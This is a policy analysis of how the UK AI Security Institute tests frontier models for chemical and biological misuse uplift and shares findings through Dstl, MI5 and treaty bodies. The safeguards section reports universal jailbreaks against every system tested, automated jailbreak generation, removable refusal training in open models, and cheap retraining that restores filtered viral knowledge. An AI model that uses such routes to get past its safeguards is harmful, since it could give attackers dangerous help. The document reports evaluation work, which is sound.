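None of these tests includes a person trying to follow a model's advice. To measure uplift, researchers need to give a model to one group of people, give another group only the internet, and compare how they do.

AISI found that non-experts who used leading models to write a protocol for a virology procedure had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable one, compared with people who used only the internet. The confidence interval was 2.8 to 7.9, so the effect is unlikely to be chance. Odds are successes divided by failures, so people with a model were not necessarily 4.7 times as likely to succeed. The institute did not publish the underlying percentages, but if 20% of the internet group had written a workable protocol, about 54% of the model group would have done so, which is 2.7 times the rate.

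The institute has published less about its studies in real laboratories. It reported that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had a model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Without a figure for people who had no model, this doesn't measure uplift. The participants who used the model most may also have been the most determined, and might have done better anyway.

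A much more careful study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026), came from outside the institute. Hong and colleagues describe it as the largest public randomised trial of how AI models affect novices' work in dual-use biology. They assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with either AI models or the internet only. They registered the trial in advance, settled their statistical methods before they knew who was in which group, and used independent judges.

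Of the novices with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. If the groups were about equal in size, that is four people in one group and five in the other. The models clearly did not turn beginners into competent virologists. But nearly everyone in both groups failed, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. A model might have helped many people with individual tasks without getting them through the whole sequence.

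In a later analysis of the trial that treated the tasks separately, success on a typical task was estimated to be about 1.4 times as likely with a model (interval 0.74 to 2.62). The data therefore fit anything from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling. The best guess is a modest benefit, but the trial can't rule out that the models had no effect or that they helped a good deal.

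Novices may struggle to use a model's help in the laboratory, which could explain why the effect was so small even though models score well on questions. Before describing their results, Hong and colleagues noted that question sets don't show whether novices can get expert-level help from a model or apply it over a long, complicated series of steps. A beginner may not know what to ask, or may not recognise a bad answer. Laboratory work also depends on manual skill, which people mostly learn by practice. The institute found a much larger effect for written plans, which fits this explanation because writing a plan is the part of the job that a language model can do almost alone.

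The age of the models is another possible reason. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, when the institute was only beginning to see models beat experts at troubleshooting from photographs, a kind of help that would be especially useful to a novice in the laboratory. Newer models may give more uplift, but higher scores on question sets are poor evidence of this, since high scores had already failed to predict much success in the laboratory.

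Even a successful trial of this kind would cover only part of what an attacker has to do. Most tests of biological risk focus on designing and producing a dangerous organism. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, who later worked on the *ReproBAIT* study, told Transformer that the operational side of developing a weapon is less well understood. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill 14 people on the Tokyo subway, but many more could have died if the cult had planned the attack better. A model might have helped the cult with that planning even if it was no help in the laboratory.

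The risk of a biological attack also depends on intent. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and medicine each year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that having the skills does not necessarily make someone want to use a biological weapon.

The institute has published less evidence on chemistry than on biology. It has released scores on chemistry questions, but its published protocols, its uplift figure and its most detailed safeguard results all concern biology. The UK would therefore currently have more evidence to share with BWC members than with the OPCW's scientists.

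### Getting past a model's safeguards

A model's dangerous knowledge poses less risk if the model refuses to share it. Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, and some also use separate systems to detect dangerous conversations. The institute's red team tries to defeat these safeguards with jailbreaks, which are ways of asking that make a model answer when it should refuse. A universal jailbreak works for a wide range of harmful requests to the same model.

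AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, and the jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those from an equally capable model with no safeguards. But the strongest safeguards had become much harder to beat. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier one in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, but needed a new method and more than 7 hours to break the later one, about 40 times as much effort.

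Two systems are not enough to establish a trend, and the institute found that some very recent models were still easy to break. More capable models were not reliably safer, because protection depended mainly on how much work the company had put into it. Companies put more work into guarding against biological misuse than into most other subjects. Jailbreaking may also get easier. In February 2026 the institute described an automated technique that it said generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the hours an expert needs to break a safeguard may overstate how long it would hold.

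A jailbreak test also doesn't show that the answers would help. A model can comply with a harmful request but give wrong instructions, or correct ones that a beginner can't follow. A full assessment needs the jailbreak result, the accuracy of the answer and some evidence about the person using it.

Open models are harder still to protect. Users can cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests and switch off any monitoring. The developer can't fix a weakness in copies that people already have. One possible defence is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it.

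Removing text about dual-use biology from training data seems to work better for chatbots than for biological tools. *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025, reports that language models trained without this text kept their general abilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the missing knowledge.

In one of its posts of 26 October 2026, the institute was less hopeful about protein models. It reported that filtering their training data was effective and selective, but not necessarily durable. The underlying study appears to be *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data of a family of models, which made the models worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins and left their other abilities largely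 intact. Training the models on the missing virus families restored the lost performance and cost only about $80 in computing time, even for the largest model.

The two results are compatible because the researchers tested different kinds of model and measured different abilities. But for biological tools, $80 is a very small obstacle. Someone would still need the right data and enough skill to use it, which again suggests that controlling the data may matter more than controlling the model.

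### How the institute gets access, and how it can lose it

The institute can run most of these tests on any model on sale, but some of the most useful ones need the developer's help. When a public model refuses a biology question, testers learn that the safeguard worked but learn little about what the model knows. *ReproBAIT*, for example, has no results for Claude Fable 5 because the model refused the task.

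Between May and August 2025, OpenAI worked with the institute on biological-misuse safeguards for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and gave it much more access than a public user gets. According to CyberScoop, the company supplied unreleased versions of its safeguards, test models with no safeguards, internal policy guidance and access to its monitoring models. Testers can use a model with no safeguards to measure its knowledge separately from the protection that safeguards add. They don't always have such good access, and AISI has warned that it may underestimate what models can do, because it often can't train them further and doesn't always give them as much computing power or as many tools as a determined user might.

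The institute has voluntary arrangements with several companies, including a research agreement with Google DeepMind that it expanded in December 2025 and a collaboration with Microsoft that began in May 2026. In April 2024 it agreed with its American counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them, and by the end of that year the two institutes had tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model together before release.

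None of this obliges a company to hand over its next model, and a foreign government can also block access. Earlier in 2026 the Trump administration blocked foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Downing Street, then under Starmer, lobbied for an exemption but seemed likely to fail, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. In October the institute published an analysis of how Mythos 5 had behaved in one of the institute's own tests, so it did work with that model at some point.

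The September interruption began when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on the first of the month without giving it to the institute. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. De Zoete told Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

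Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior American official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The British government said only that the institute was still working closely with the US government and both companies.

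The White House had asked only for a delay, but a delay can do nearly as much damage as a permanent ban if the American review ends just before a model goes on sale. Laboratory studies with novices take a long time to run, and even a question set needs someone to check the results. The request was apparently about the security of American computer systems, but it applied to whole models, so it would have delayed the chemical and biological tests along with the cyber ones.

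In October the government said the problem had eased. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* cited a Telegraph report that Washington had reversed its position after lobbying by Narayan. On 12 October Narayan said the institute's scientists were testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name all the models, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, and ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely.

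His statement doesn't settle whether access is back to normal, because the White House request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, and the only model he named was Google's. He also said he was "very confident" that the UK would be able to test the latest models, which is not a guarantee. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be realistic about how permanent any arrangement is.

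The move to the Cabinet Office may have helped Narayan's lobbying a little, but Starmer's Downing Street had taken up the earlier dispute while the institute was still in the science department. American companies own most of the models the institute needs, and the US government can ask them to wait, whichever department the institute belongs to.

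## Checking findings with Porton Down and the intelligence agencies

A model that answers troubleshooting questions well has some knowledge of laboratory science. But a test can't show whether the model helps with a step that stops people from making weapons, or whether anyone who wants a weapon could use the help. Whether the model makes an attack more likely depends on both. The institute has cautioned that results from controlled tests may not carry over to real-world work (EconoTimes, *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks*, 2026).

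How much a model raises the chance of a successful attack depends on which step it helps with. Suppose, for example, that an attack takes two steps, and an attacker has a 90% chance of managing the first and a 5% chance of managing the second. If the two chances are independent, the attacker has a 4.5% chance of managing both. A model that raises the 90% to 99% increases the overall chance only to about 5%, while one that raises the 5% to 10% doubles it to 9%. Testers can measure the improvement, but they need someone who knows about weapons to supply the starting figures.

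Dstl's scientists at Porton Down are the obvious people to ask, although some obstacles to making a biological weapon lie outside the laboratory. A model that designs a piece of DNA is more dangerous if its user can buy the DNA without anyone asking why. British guidance recommends that sellers screen customers and orders, but EconoTimes noted that the guidance is voluntary. The intelligence agencies know more than Dstl about who wants such a weapon and how skilled those people are.

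The Salisbury attack shows how the two kinds of evidence differ. Porton Down's chemists identified the poison as Novichok in March 2018. Gary Aitkenhead, then Dstl's chief executive, told Sky News the following month that his scientists had not established where it was made, and that the government had used other sources to reach its conclusion about Russia. Boris Johnson, the foreign secretary, had already implied on German television that the laboratory was certain of the Russian origin. The contradiction embarrassed the government and helped Russia cast doubt on the British case. A minister would make the same mistake by claiming that Porton Down had "confirmed" an AI threat when its chemists had only confirmed that a recipe would work.

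### What Porton Down can judge

Porton Down's scientists develop detectors, protective clothing and medical treatments against chemical and biological weapons, and identify unknown poisons and germs. They need to handle real chemical and biological agents to do this, which the treaties banning these weapons allow for protective work. The staff therefore have practical knowledge that few civilian scientists can lawfully get.

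The easiest way to use that knowledge is to have a weapons scientist read the instructions a model produces and mark what is wrong or missing. The scientist could also judge whether a missing detail would delay a trained chemist or only a beginner, which an automated score doesn't show. A stronger check is to try the procedure in a laboratory with a harmless substitute for the dangerous substance.

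Following a model's instructions with a real weapons agent would be the most convincing check, but also the most awkward. In 2001 The New York Times revealed that the Pentagon had built a small germ factory from commercially available equipment to find out whether terrorists could do so unnoticed. The project, called Bacchus, produced only a harmless substitute, but critics still complained that other states could mistake such secret work for a weapons programme. If Porton Down tested an AI-written recipe for a pathogen, the UK might have to defend the experiment to the members of the Biological Weapons Convention it was trying to warn.

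Porton Down already has a formal role with the OPCW in The Hague as one of its designated laboratories, which analyse samples that OPCW inspectors collect. It is designated for both environmental samples, such as soil, and biomedical samples, such as blood. Laboratories must keep passing the OPCW's proficiency tests to stay on the list. After the Salisbury attack, the OPCW collected its own samples and sent them to designated laboratories, whose results confirmed the UK's identification of the poison.

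OPCW designation certifies Porton Down's skill in chemical analysis but gives no official standing to its scientists' opinions of a language model. Still, OPCW staff know Porton Down's work, so they should be more likely to take a British paper on AI and chemistry seriously. The BWC has no comparable scheme, so a biological finding would not have this advantage.

### What is known of the partnership

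When the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced the partnership with Dstl in February 2025, it gave no staff numbers or budget, listed no joint tests and named no shared building. Kyle added none of these details when he told Parliament about the partnership ten days later.

The subject of the partnership is uncertain. Both announcements gave chemical and biological weapons as an example of the risks the institute studies, but Dstl also researches AI and cyber security. A joint project therefore need not involve Porton Down's laboratories. Government bodies can also work together by lending each other staff, without a contract that outsiders could find.

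The government gave several reasons for bringing the institute closer to the security bodies. Kyle argued that the UK couldn't get the economic benefits of AI unless it reduced the risks, and promised to share the institute's research with allies. His department said in a press release that the institute's work would also give policymakers better evidence and raise public confidence in AI, so that more people would use it. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had focused on security from the start and presented the change as a continuation of that work.

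Khlaaf (2025), the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the turn towards defence. She also warned that the government might, in the name of security, examine AI systems superficially and give them "a clean chit before they are ready". She argued that advanced models have their own security weaknesses, and that an adversary might extract sensitive data from a model trained on it. She wanted independent evaluation insulated from partnerships with industry.

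The warning about data matters for Porton Down. If officials trained a model on the laboratory's records to speed up its assessments, anyone who stole or manipulated the model might learn what the records contained. Nothing in the two announcements suggests such a plan, but it would be tempting for an organisation with few weapons experts and many results to check.

Khlaaf's point about industry is also somewhat persuasive. The institute depends on AI companies for access, and if ministers expect testing to raise public confidence, testers may feel some pressure to produce reassuring results. A check by Dstl could reduce that problem, because its chemists don't need a company's goodwill to judge whether a procedure would work. The Ministry of Defence wants to use AI itself, but that gives a chemist little reason to change an answer about nerve agents. Khlaaf's objection is stronger against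 using the institute's tests to approve AI for military work than against asking Porton Down to check a result.

### Cyber links and weapons links

Much more is public about the institute's cyber links than about its weapons links. In Munich, Kyle mentioned the institute's research on chemical and biological weapons and, separately, its use of the NCSC's expertise.

The NCSC also publishes forecasts. It expects that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known weaknesses in old technology across the country's critical infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Outsiders can compare this forecast with the institute's published results on hacking, and in 2028 they can check whether it was right.

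In 2023 the institute's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, appointed GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, and the deputy national security adviser to its advisory board. This gave senior intelligence officials a formal way to influence the work before the institute had its present name or any announced partnership with Dstl. However, Keast-Butler's appointment is not evidence that GCHQ checks results.

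The Laboratory for AI Security Research also focuses mainly on cyber security. The government launched it in November 2024 with about £8 million to study how AI affects national security and how to protect AI systems from attack. Its partners include GCHQ, the NCSC, Dstl, the institute, the University of Oxford and the Alan Turing Institute. Staff from Dstl and the institute therefore have a shared setting for research, but a laboratory that studies attacks on software is unlikely to determine whether a chemical synthesis would work.

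The Home Office leads on terrorism, so its link with the Institute is more relevant to the weapons problem. But the press release gave only one example of what the Institute and the Home Office's joint team on criminal misuse works on, which was the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. Lord Hanson of Flint, a Home Office minister, told Parliament in November 2025 that the department was also working with the intelligence agencies on the risks of AI. He was answering a question about AI systems that act on their own, so his statement is only indirect evidence of work on weapons.

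### What MI5's director general said

Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, said in his annual speech on 13 October 2026 that MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. He said AI's potential to change the threat from biological weapons was "not yet realised", but called it "the misuse case to which I'd attach greatest weight", according to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*.

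Answering questions afterwards, McCallum described two dangers. If a model's guardrails failed, people with little skill might get knowledge they had lacked. AI might also generate new pathogens. He said that many terrorists had wanted chemical, biological or radiological weapons over the past 25 years but had found them hard to get. Some reports combined these points. For example, NDTV's *Iran, Russia, AI, Terrorists* summarised his main concern as terrorists developing biological weapons or creating new pathogens, although in the quoted answer he didn't say who might use AI to create them.

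His remarks are useful evidence about intent, because MI5 is well placed to know what terrorists want. If difficulty has held them back from using biological weapons, a model that makes those weapons easier to develop is a real concern. But in these reports he gave no probability and named no group that was using AI to pursue one. He described a risk that MI5 takes seriously, and the reports don't show whether he drew on the institute's results.

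McCallum's condition about guardrails bears directly on the institute's jailbreak tests, which an expert carried out. MI5 would want to know how long an unskilled terrorist would need, or whether one could buy or copy someone else's method, and the published times for experts don't settle either question.

Others think the bigger danger comes from people who already have some training. In an interview summarised by Robert Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Richard Moulange argued that researchers had concentrated too much on novices and too little on these mid-tier actors. He also remained deeply concerned about state weapons programmes. The weak results for novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues give his argument some support. The two men's concerns are compatible, but they call for different tests, because a trial with beginners provides little evidence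 about a microbiologist who is stuck on one step. The intelligence agencies are most likely to know which kind of attacker to prepare for.

AI companies have some evidence of their own, because they can see what their users ask. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found five cases of people using its model Claude for biological work with potential weapons applications. The cases dated from December 2025 to August 2026, and the company did not claim that the users meant harm. An intelligence agency might be able to find out more about such a user than the company could alone, and Porton Down could better judge whether Claude's answers would have helped.

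### The AI Threat Assessment Centre

McCallum also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre, which could bring much of this evidence together. MI5 launched it in 2026 and houses it at its headquarters, Thames House, according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*. Its analysts write "all-source" assessments, which combine secret intelligence with other information. They draw on expertise from the institute, the NCSC and the National Crime Agency, and will study threats including biological weapons, according to UA.News' *MI5 establishes AI threat assessment center in the UK*, which cited Politico.

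McCallum said the centre should help to prevent agencies from giving conflicting assessments. El Balad's *جهاز الأمن الداخلي البريطاني*, an Egyptian report also based on Politico, explained that the centre's analysts will decide how to rank AI threats, while the government will decide what to do about them. That separation is sensible, because an analyst who had to defend a policy might be slower to admit that the evidence for it had weakened.

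Oddly, the list of contributors doesn't include Dstl. The list may be incomplete, and the centre's analysts could consult Porton Down without making it a formal partner. If they don't, the centre would have experts on AI and terrorism but nobody who has handled a nerve agent, which would be a serious gap for chemical and biological findings.

MI5 already houses similar centres for terrorism and for threats from other states. The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, which opened in 2003, brings together staff from many departments and sets the national threat level for terrorism. A similar arrangement for AI would let the institute's specialists work beside intelligence analysts every day, but the reports on the new centre don't explain how it will use the specialists.

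The institute's relationship with the agencies has become more definite over the past year. In October 2025 McCallum said only that the public would expect MI5, GCHQ and the institute to be "thinking deeply" about AI systems that might escape human control, according to The Independent's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI* (2025). In 2026 he said that MI5, GCHQ and MI6 were "working closely" with the institute on the risks he had described, which included biological weapons, according to Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026). This was clearer than Kyle's statement in February 2025, which referred only to "the national security community".

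MI5 may have set up the centre independently of the institute's move to the Cabinet Office. It launched the centre in 2026, but McCallum didn't give a month in the published accounts. MI5 also answers to the Home Secretary, so a judgement about an AI weapons threat could reach ministers through the Home Office as well as the Cabinet Office.

The agencies can also brief the cabinet directly. The heads of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ briefed ministers on AI in October 2026, according to a Times report relayed in Okaz's *الاستخبارات البريطانية*. McCallum reportedly told them that AI was the most important thing they should be thinking about. The briefing was part of a roughly yearly threat review, not a response to an imminent attack.

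### What a civilian home makes easier and harder

A civilian institute can recruit widely and publish its methods, but its staff have to work with defence and intelligence bodies when a result concerns weapons. One difficulty is that the newest closed models usually run on their developers' computers, so a Porton Down chemist who asked one about a secret detail of a nerve agent would be sending that detail to a private company. The chemist could ask a less sensitive question, but the answer would be a weaker guide to the real danger.

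Putting the model on a secure government computer solves this problem if the developer agrees. In 2024, Anthropic let experts from the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, test Claude on a top-secret system. The agency later gave the company a list of signs that a conversation about nuclear technology might be dangerous, at a level of secrecy that allowed the company's staff to read it. Porton Down could help developers in the same way without giving away what it knows. The institute's place in the Cabinet Office would make little difference, because the arrangement would depend on the developer and the owners of the secure computers.

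Security clearances can also prevent staff from explaining a correction to their colleagues. Suppose a Dstl scientist finds that a test question rests on a mistaken idea of how a weapon works, and the correct explanation is secret. The scientist can explain the mistake to a cleared member of the institute's staff, who can't pass the explanation to an uncleared colleague. The colleague might have to drop the question without knowing why, or keep using it. The institute's staff from the intelligence agencies can help, but only if they work closely with the people who write the tests.

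The institute also has to compete for Dstl's and MI5's time. Dstl works mainly for the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces, and the Defence Secretary can put their needs first. McCallum said MI5's caseload of threats from foreign states has quadrupled in ten years. An analyst working on a Russian sabotage plot may reasonably leave a question about a chatbot until later. Delay matters more now because MI5's specialists have found that the developments they expected over five years are arriving sooner, El Balad reported.

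The Cabinet Office may help with priorities, since officials in its National Security Secretariat can ask the defence ministry and MI5 to treat a finding as urgent. They can't order either to do so, but they can take the problem to the Prime Minister.

A civilian department can publish findings more easily, but a secret check can leave the public with a misleading picture. For example, the institute might publish a high score for written protocols, and Porton Down might later find that most of them would fail. If the reason is secret, the score would stay on the website without a correction. Conversely, the institute might publish a modest score for a skill that weapons scientists privately consider the last real obstacle.

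### How an outsider could tell that a finding had been checked

The clearest sign would be a statement of who checked the finding and what they concluded. The Salisbury dispute shows that naming Dstl as a partner is not enough. Some of the institute's published research names outside specialists, such as the SecureBio researchers who helped test whether AI agents could rebuild biological tools. But they were co-authors, so they couldn't provide an independent check on the study.

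Wording can also help readers identify an intelligence judgement. British intelligence analysts use a standard scale in which "likely" means a probability of roughly 55% to 75% and "highly likely" means 80% to 90%. The NCSC used "likely" in its forecast for 2028. If it meant the word in that sense, readers can tell roughly how confident it was. The published accounts of McCallum's remarks on biological weapons contain no such estimate. A judgement about weapons would be easier to recognise if the new threat centre published its assessments using the scale's terms.

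Laboratory evidence would also help, especially if it came from someone other than the original testers and included the procedure's success rate. The institute's own laboratory check of AI-written protocols is the nearest public example, but it does not give a success rate.

A good threat assessment would also explain which obstacle to a weapon the model removes. A sceptical government would most want to see this detail, but publishing it is dangerous because it would show an attacker where to seek help. The government could avoid the danger by stating only that Dstl had reviewed a particular result and agreed with it. Neither the two February 2025 announcements nor the press accounts of McCallum's speech contain such a statement.

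## How the Cabinet Office and the Foreign Office turn evidence into a UK position

If scientists at Porton Down agree with one of the institute's findings about pathogens, officials then have to agree what the UK will tell other countries about it and what it will ask them to do. Russia belongs to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), so it sees anything the UK shares with all members. The people who understand the finding best may therefore be the least willing to include it in a working paper.

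The table shows how this process most likely works. A step is documented if officials or outside experts have described it, and inferred if it is based only on each department's responsibilities.

| Step | Who probably takes it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Leading on policy | The Counter Proliferation and Arms Control Centre (CPACC) at the Foreign Office | Documented |
| Supplying weapons science | Dstl | Documented for the BWC in general, inferred for AI |
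| Consulting other departments | CPACC asks the Cabinet Office, the defence, home and energy departments and the intelligence agencies | Inferred |
| Clearing the text | Foreign Office officials, and ministers if the policy is new or disputed | Inferred |
| Speaking at the meeting | Diplomats in Geneva for the BWC and The Hague for the CWC | Documented |
| Advising the diplomats there | CPACC officials and Dstl scientists | Inferred |
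| Acting as national authority for the CWC | The energy department | Documented |

### Who writes the text and who clears it

CPACC leads on the BWC because the government has made it responsible for stopping states and other groups from developing, acquiring or using biological weapons. This is one of 15 outcomes in the national biosecurity strategy, according to the government's progress report of 14 July, *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026). The strategy doesn't give CPACC the same duty for chemical weapons, but CPACC's general job of handling arms-control treaties covers the CWC.

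The UK uses research at Porton Down to inform its position on science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention. Klein, Hobson and Sundaram (2023) noted this in *Ninth Review Conference of the Biological Weapons Convention*, after a Cambridge workshop of 19 experts, some from government. An AI finding would also need someone who can explain what the model did and how well the test measured it, and the institute's staff are the obvious choice.

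The institute's findings would have to arrive early. Delegations have largely settled their positions before a major meeting begins, according to Klein and colleagues, so a finding that arrived the week before would probably change nothing. Diplomats also change posts often and take their technical knowledge with them, and several people at the workshop thought officials could not keep up with new technology. The institute may therefore have to explain to new diplomats every few years what uplift is, and why a high score on a question set proves little.

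CPACC would presumably write a draft and send it round the departments. Dstl might object to a sentence that reveals too much about a weapon, and the institute might object to one that overstates a result. The agencies might object to anything that hints at what they know. The AI company could also complicate matters, since it may have shared an unreleased model in confidence. If officials settle these points themselves, ministers may need only a short summary. A new policy, such as asking every BWC member to test AI models for biological risks, would probably need collective agreement.

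The form of a document also affects how much clearance it needs. A non-paper is an informal document that does not commit the government circulating it. Officials can usually clear one more easily than a formal proposal, so an early finding about AI might well appear in a non-paper. The UK recently presented BWC members with a non-paper on 50 years of advances in the life sciences and how they should shape a scientific advisory mechanism for the treaty.

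Chemical findings also involve the energy department, which is the UK's national authority for the CWC. Every member of the convention has to name one to deal with the OPCW. The role includes collecting declarations from chemical companies and helping with inspections. The department's officials know the chemical industry well but have no particular reason to know about language models. They would probably hear about a chemical finding early, through their department's staff in CPACC.

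### The Navalny evidence

The best recent example of laboratory evidence becoming a UK treaty position is the case of Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024. The UK worked with Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands on samples from Navalny, and the five countries concluded that Russia had poisoned him with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. According to the UK government, British officials then presented the findings to the bodies of the chemical and biological weapons conventions. The case did not involve AI, but it shows that the UK can clear sensitive scientific evidence internally and present it to other states.

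An AI finding would be harder to present than the Navalny evidence, which concerned a real victim and a state that the UK accused of breaking the treaties. An AI test result usually doesn't implicate anyone, and shows only that some step towards a weapon has become easier. Other countries would also find it harder to check, because several laboratories can analyse the same kind of sample but few governments could repeat a test that the institute ran on an unreleased model without safeguards. The United States could, which makes American support more valuable for an AI paper than for most others.

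The UK would probably look for partners in any case. Klein and colleagues found that countries do much of the Biological Weapons Convention's work in pairs or regional groups, which write joint papers and hold events alongside the main meetings. Joint authors would make a British paper more persuasive, but each country would also have to clear the text within its own government.

### The Biological Security Strategy

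The main written link between the institute and the officials who handle the BWC is the UK Biological Security Strategy. The government published it in June 2023 to cover natural outbreaks, accidents and deliberate attacks up to 2030. The previous strategy, from 2018, did not mention AI, according to the Center for Global Development, a research group in Washington and London. In the 2023 version, the government aimed to make the UK a centre for responsible AI. It also promised to build agreement among BWC members on proposals to strengthen the treaty, according to its own summary of its commitments. The institute was created five months later, so its place in the strategy comes from the progress reports.

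The Cabinet Office runs the strategy. The government promised a lead minister and a senior responsible officer, the official who answers for delivery. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience welcomed both appointments, along with an outside advisory board on chemical, biological and radiological risks. A Biological Security Coordination Unit in the Cabinet Office supports the senior official, according to HSToday's *UK to Launch Biothreats Radar*. The lead minister under Starmer was probably the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, usually a senior Cabinet Office minister, because Pat McFadden and Darren Jones signed the forewords to the last two progress reports while holding that post.

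Two groups of officials could connect an AI finding to the BWC. Directors general, who are one rank below the head of a department, meet every quarter to advance the strategy. A subgroup of departments' chief scientific advisers also meets quarterly to advise on chemical, biological and radiological security. A finding that just missed one of these meetings could wait three months for the next, although officials can deal with urgent findings sooner.

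The first progress report, the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2025), came out on 8 July 2025. In it, ministers listed the institute as a "standing capability" for evaluating how advanced AI could assist chemical and biological misuse. They also credited it with helping companies to address the risks and set their own thresholds. They promised to work for two new BWC mechanisms, one to review science and technology and one for international cooperation and assistance, but did not suggest using the institute's results to argue for either. This was a missed opportunity, because AI is a very good example of why the treaty needs to keep up with science.

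The same report described a new "all source" threat assessment for chemical, biological and radiological security, intended to help departments make policy together. MI5's new AI Threat Assessment Centre also plans to study biological weapons. If the two assessments conflicted on AI, CPACC would have to choose which to follow or ask the Cabinet Office to reconcile them.

By July 2026 the government had divided responsibility for the subject more clearly. It listed the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* under responsible innovation and international norms, an outcome assigned to DSIT, while CPACC was responsible for weapons prevention and the BWC. Neither mentions the other in the accounts of its work. The directors general, who meet in private, were presumably meant to connect the two.

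The 2026 report contained two promises that affect the institute. The government said it would publish a second *Frontier AI Trends Report*, covering biology among other subjects, within 12 months, which gives the institute until July 2027. Ministers also said they would look at options for new laws when Parliament had time, including laws to limit the risks from AI with dangerous biological abilities. If such a law passed, the UK could recommend it to other BWC members, whereas at present it could mostly recommend voluntary testing.

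Ministers published the report about a week before they abolished DSIT, so its list of responsibilities went out of date almost at once. DSIT's outcome also included rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA and support for safe biotechnology. This work probably went to the business department with science and research, while the institute went to the Cabinet Office. If so, two departments are now responsible for the outcome, and the institute's staff have to go to another department to talk to the officials working on DNA screening.

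The strategy also does less to link evidence on chemistry to policy. The chief scientists' subgroup covers chemical security, and the 2025 report mentioned the institute's work on chemical misuse, but the 15 outcomes are about biology. What happens to a finding about nerve agents would depend more on whether people in the institute, Dstl, CPACC and the energy department know each other.

Outside reviewers mostly liked the strategy but worried about delivery. The Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* called it world-leading but argued that the UK had not yet built a response to match the threat. King's College London's *Two years on, Britain's Biological Security Strategy makes strides* said the strategy's success would depend on whether the government backed its ambition with investment and coordinated plans. Some of the money has since come, including £580 million for a new laboratory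 at Porton Down. Al Mauroni, an American writer on weapons policy, was more complimentary in *The UK Has a Solid Biological Security Strategy*. He praised the British for dealing with each kind of biological risk separately, which he thought American strategies generally failed to do.

In a 2026 review of the strategy's progress for the Council on Strategic Risks, an American research group, Christopher East described its approach as deterrence by denial, which means persuading an enemy that an attack would fail. He also recalled that the council had welcomed the strategy in 2023 but called for "sustained attention on implementation", according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*. The institute's tests of safeguards fit East's description, because a model that reliably refuses to help leaves an attacker with one less way to succeed.

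### The AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the government announced another organisation with an interest in AI and biology, the AI Biosecurity Lab. It will receive £100 million of public money and operate as an independent non-profit, according to Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab*. The lab is part of a £165 million programme, and the other £65 million will pay for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures, Eastern Eye reported. The Starmer government had already announced £115 million for defences against threats from AI, partly for biological security. It's unclear whether the new money includes any of the £115 million.

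OpenAI will give the lab £100 million in computing power and credits for using its models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, access and technical help. The companies set the prices of their own models, so these contributions probably cost them less than £200 million. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that makes AI tools for biology, will work with the lab on research.

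The lab will start by using AI to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The government's announcement, published in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, names Dstl and the human and animal health agencies as partners in the wider programme. The Hindustan Times reported a further objective, to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon, which would clearly fall within the institute's remit. The government describes the work more vaguely, as research to strengthen resilience against biological risks, including those that AI makes possible, and does not mention testing models for misuse.

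The lab therefore looks unlikely to take over the institute's biological work. The Straits Times reported that the government announced the lab and an extra £120 million for the institute on the same day. In adverts that closed in September, the institute also said that its chemical and biological team would "hugely scale" its tests over the next year. The lab would be a poor replacement because it will rely on OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies whose models most need testing, for support with twice the face value of the government's. It also has no announced role in chemistry.

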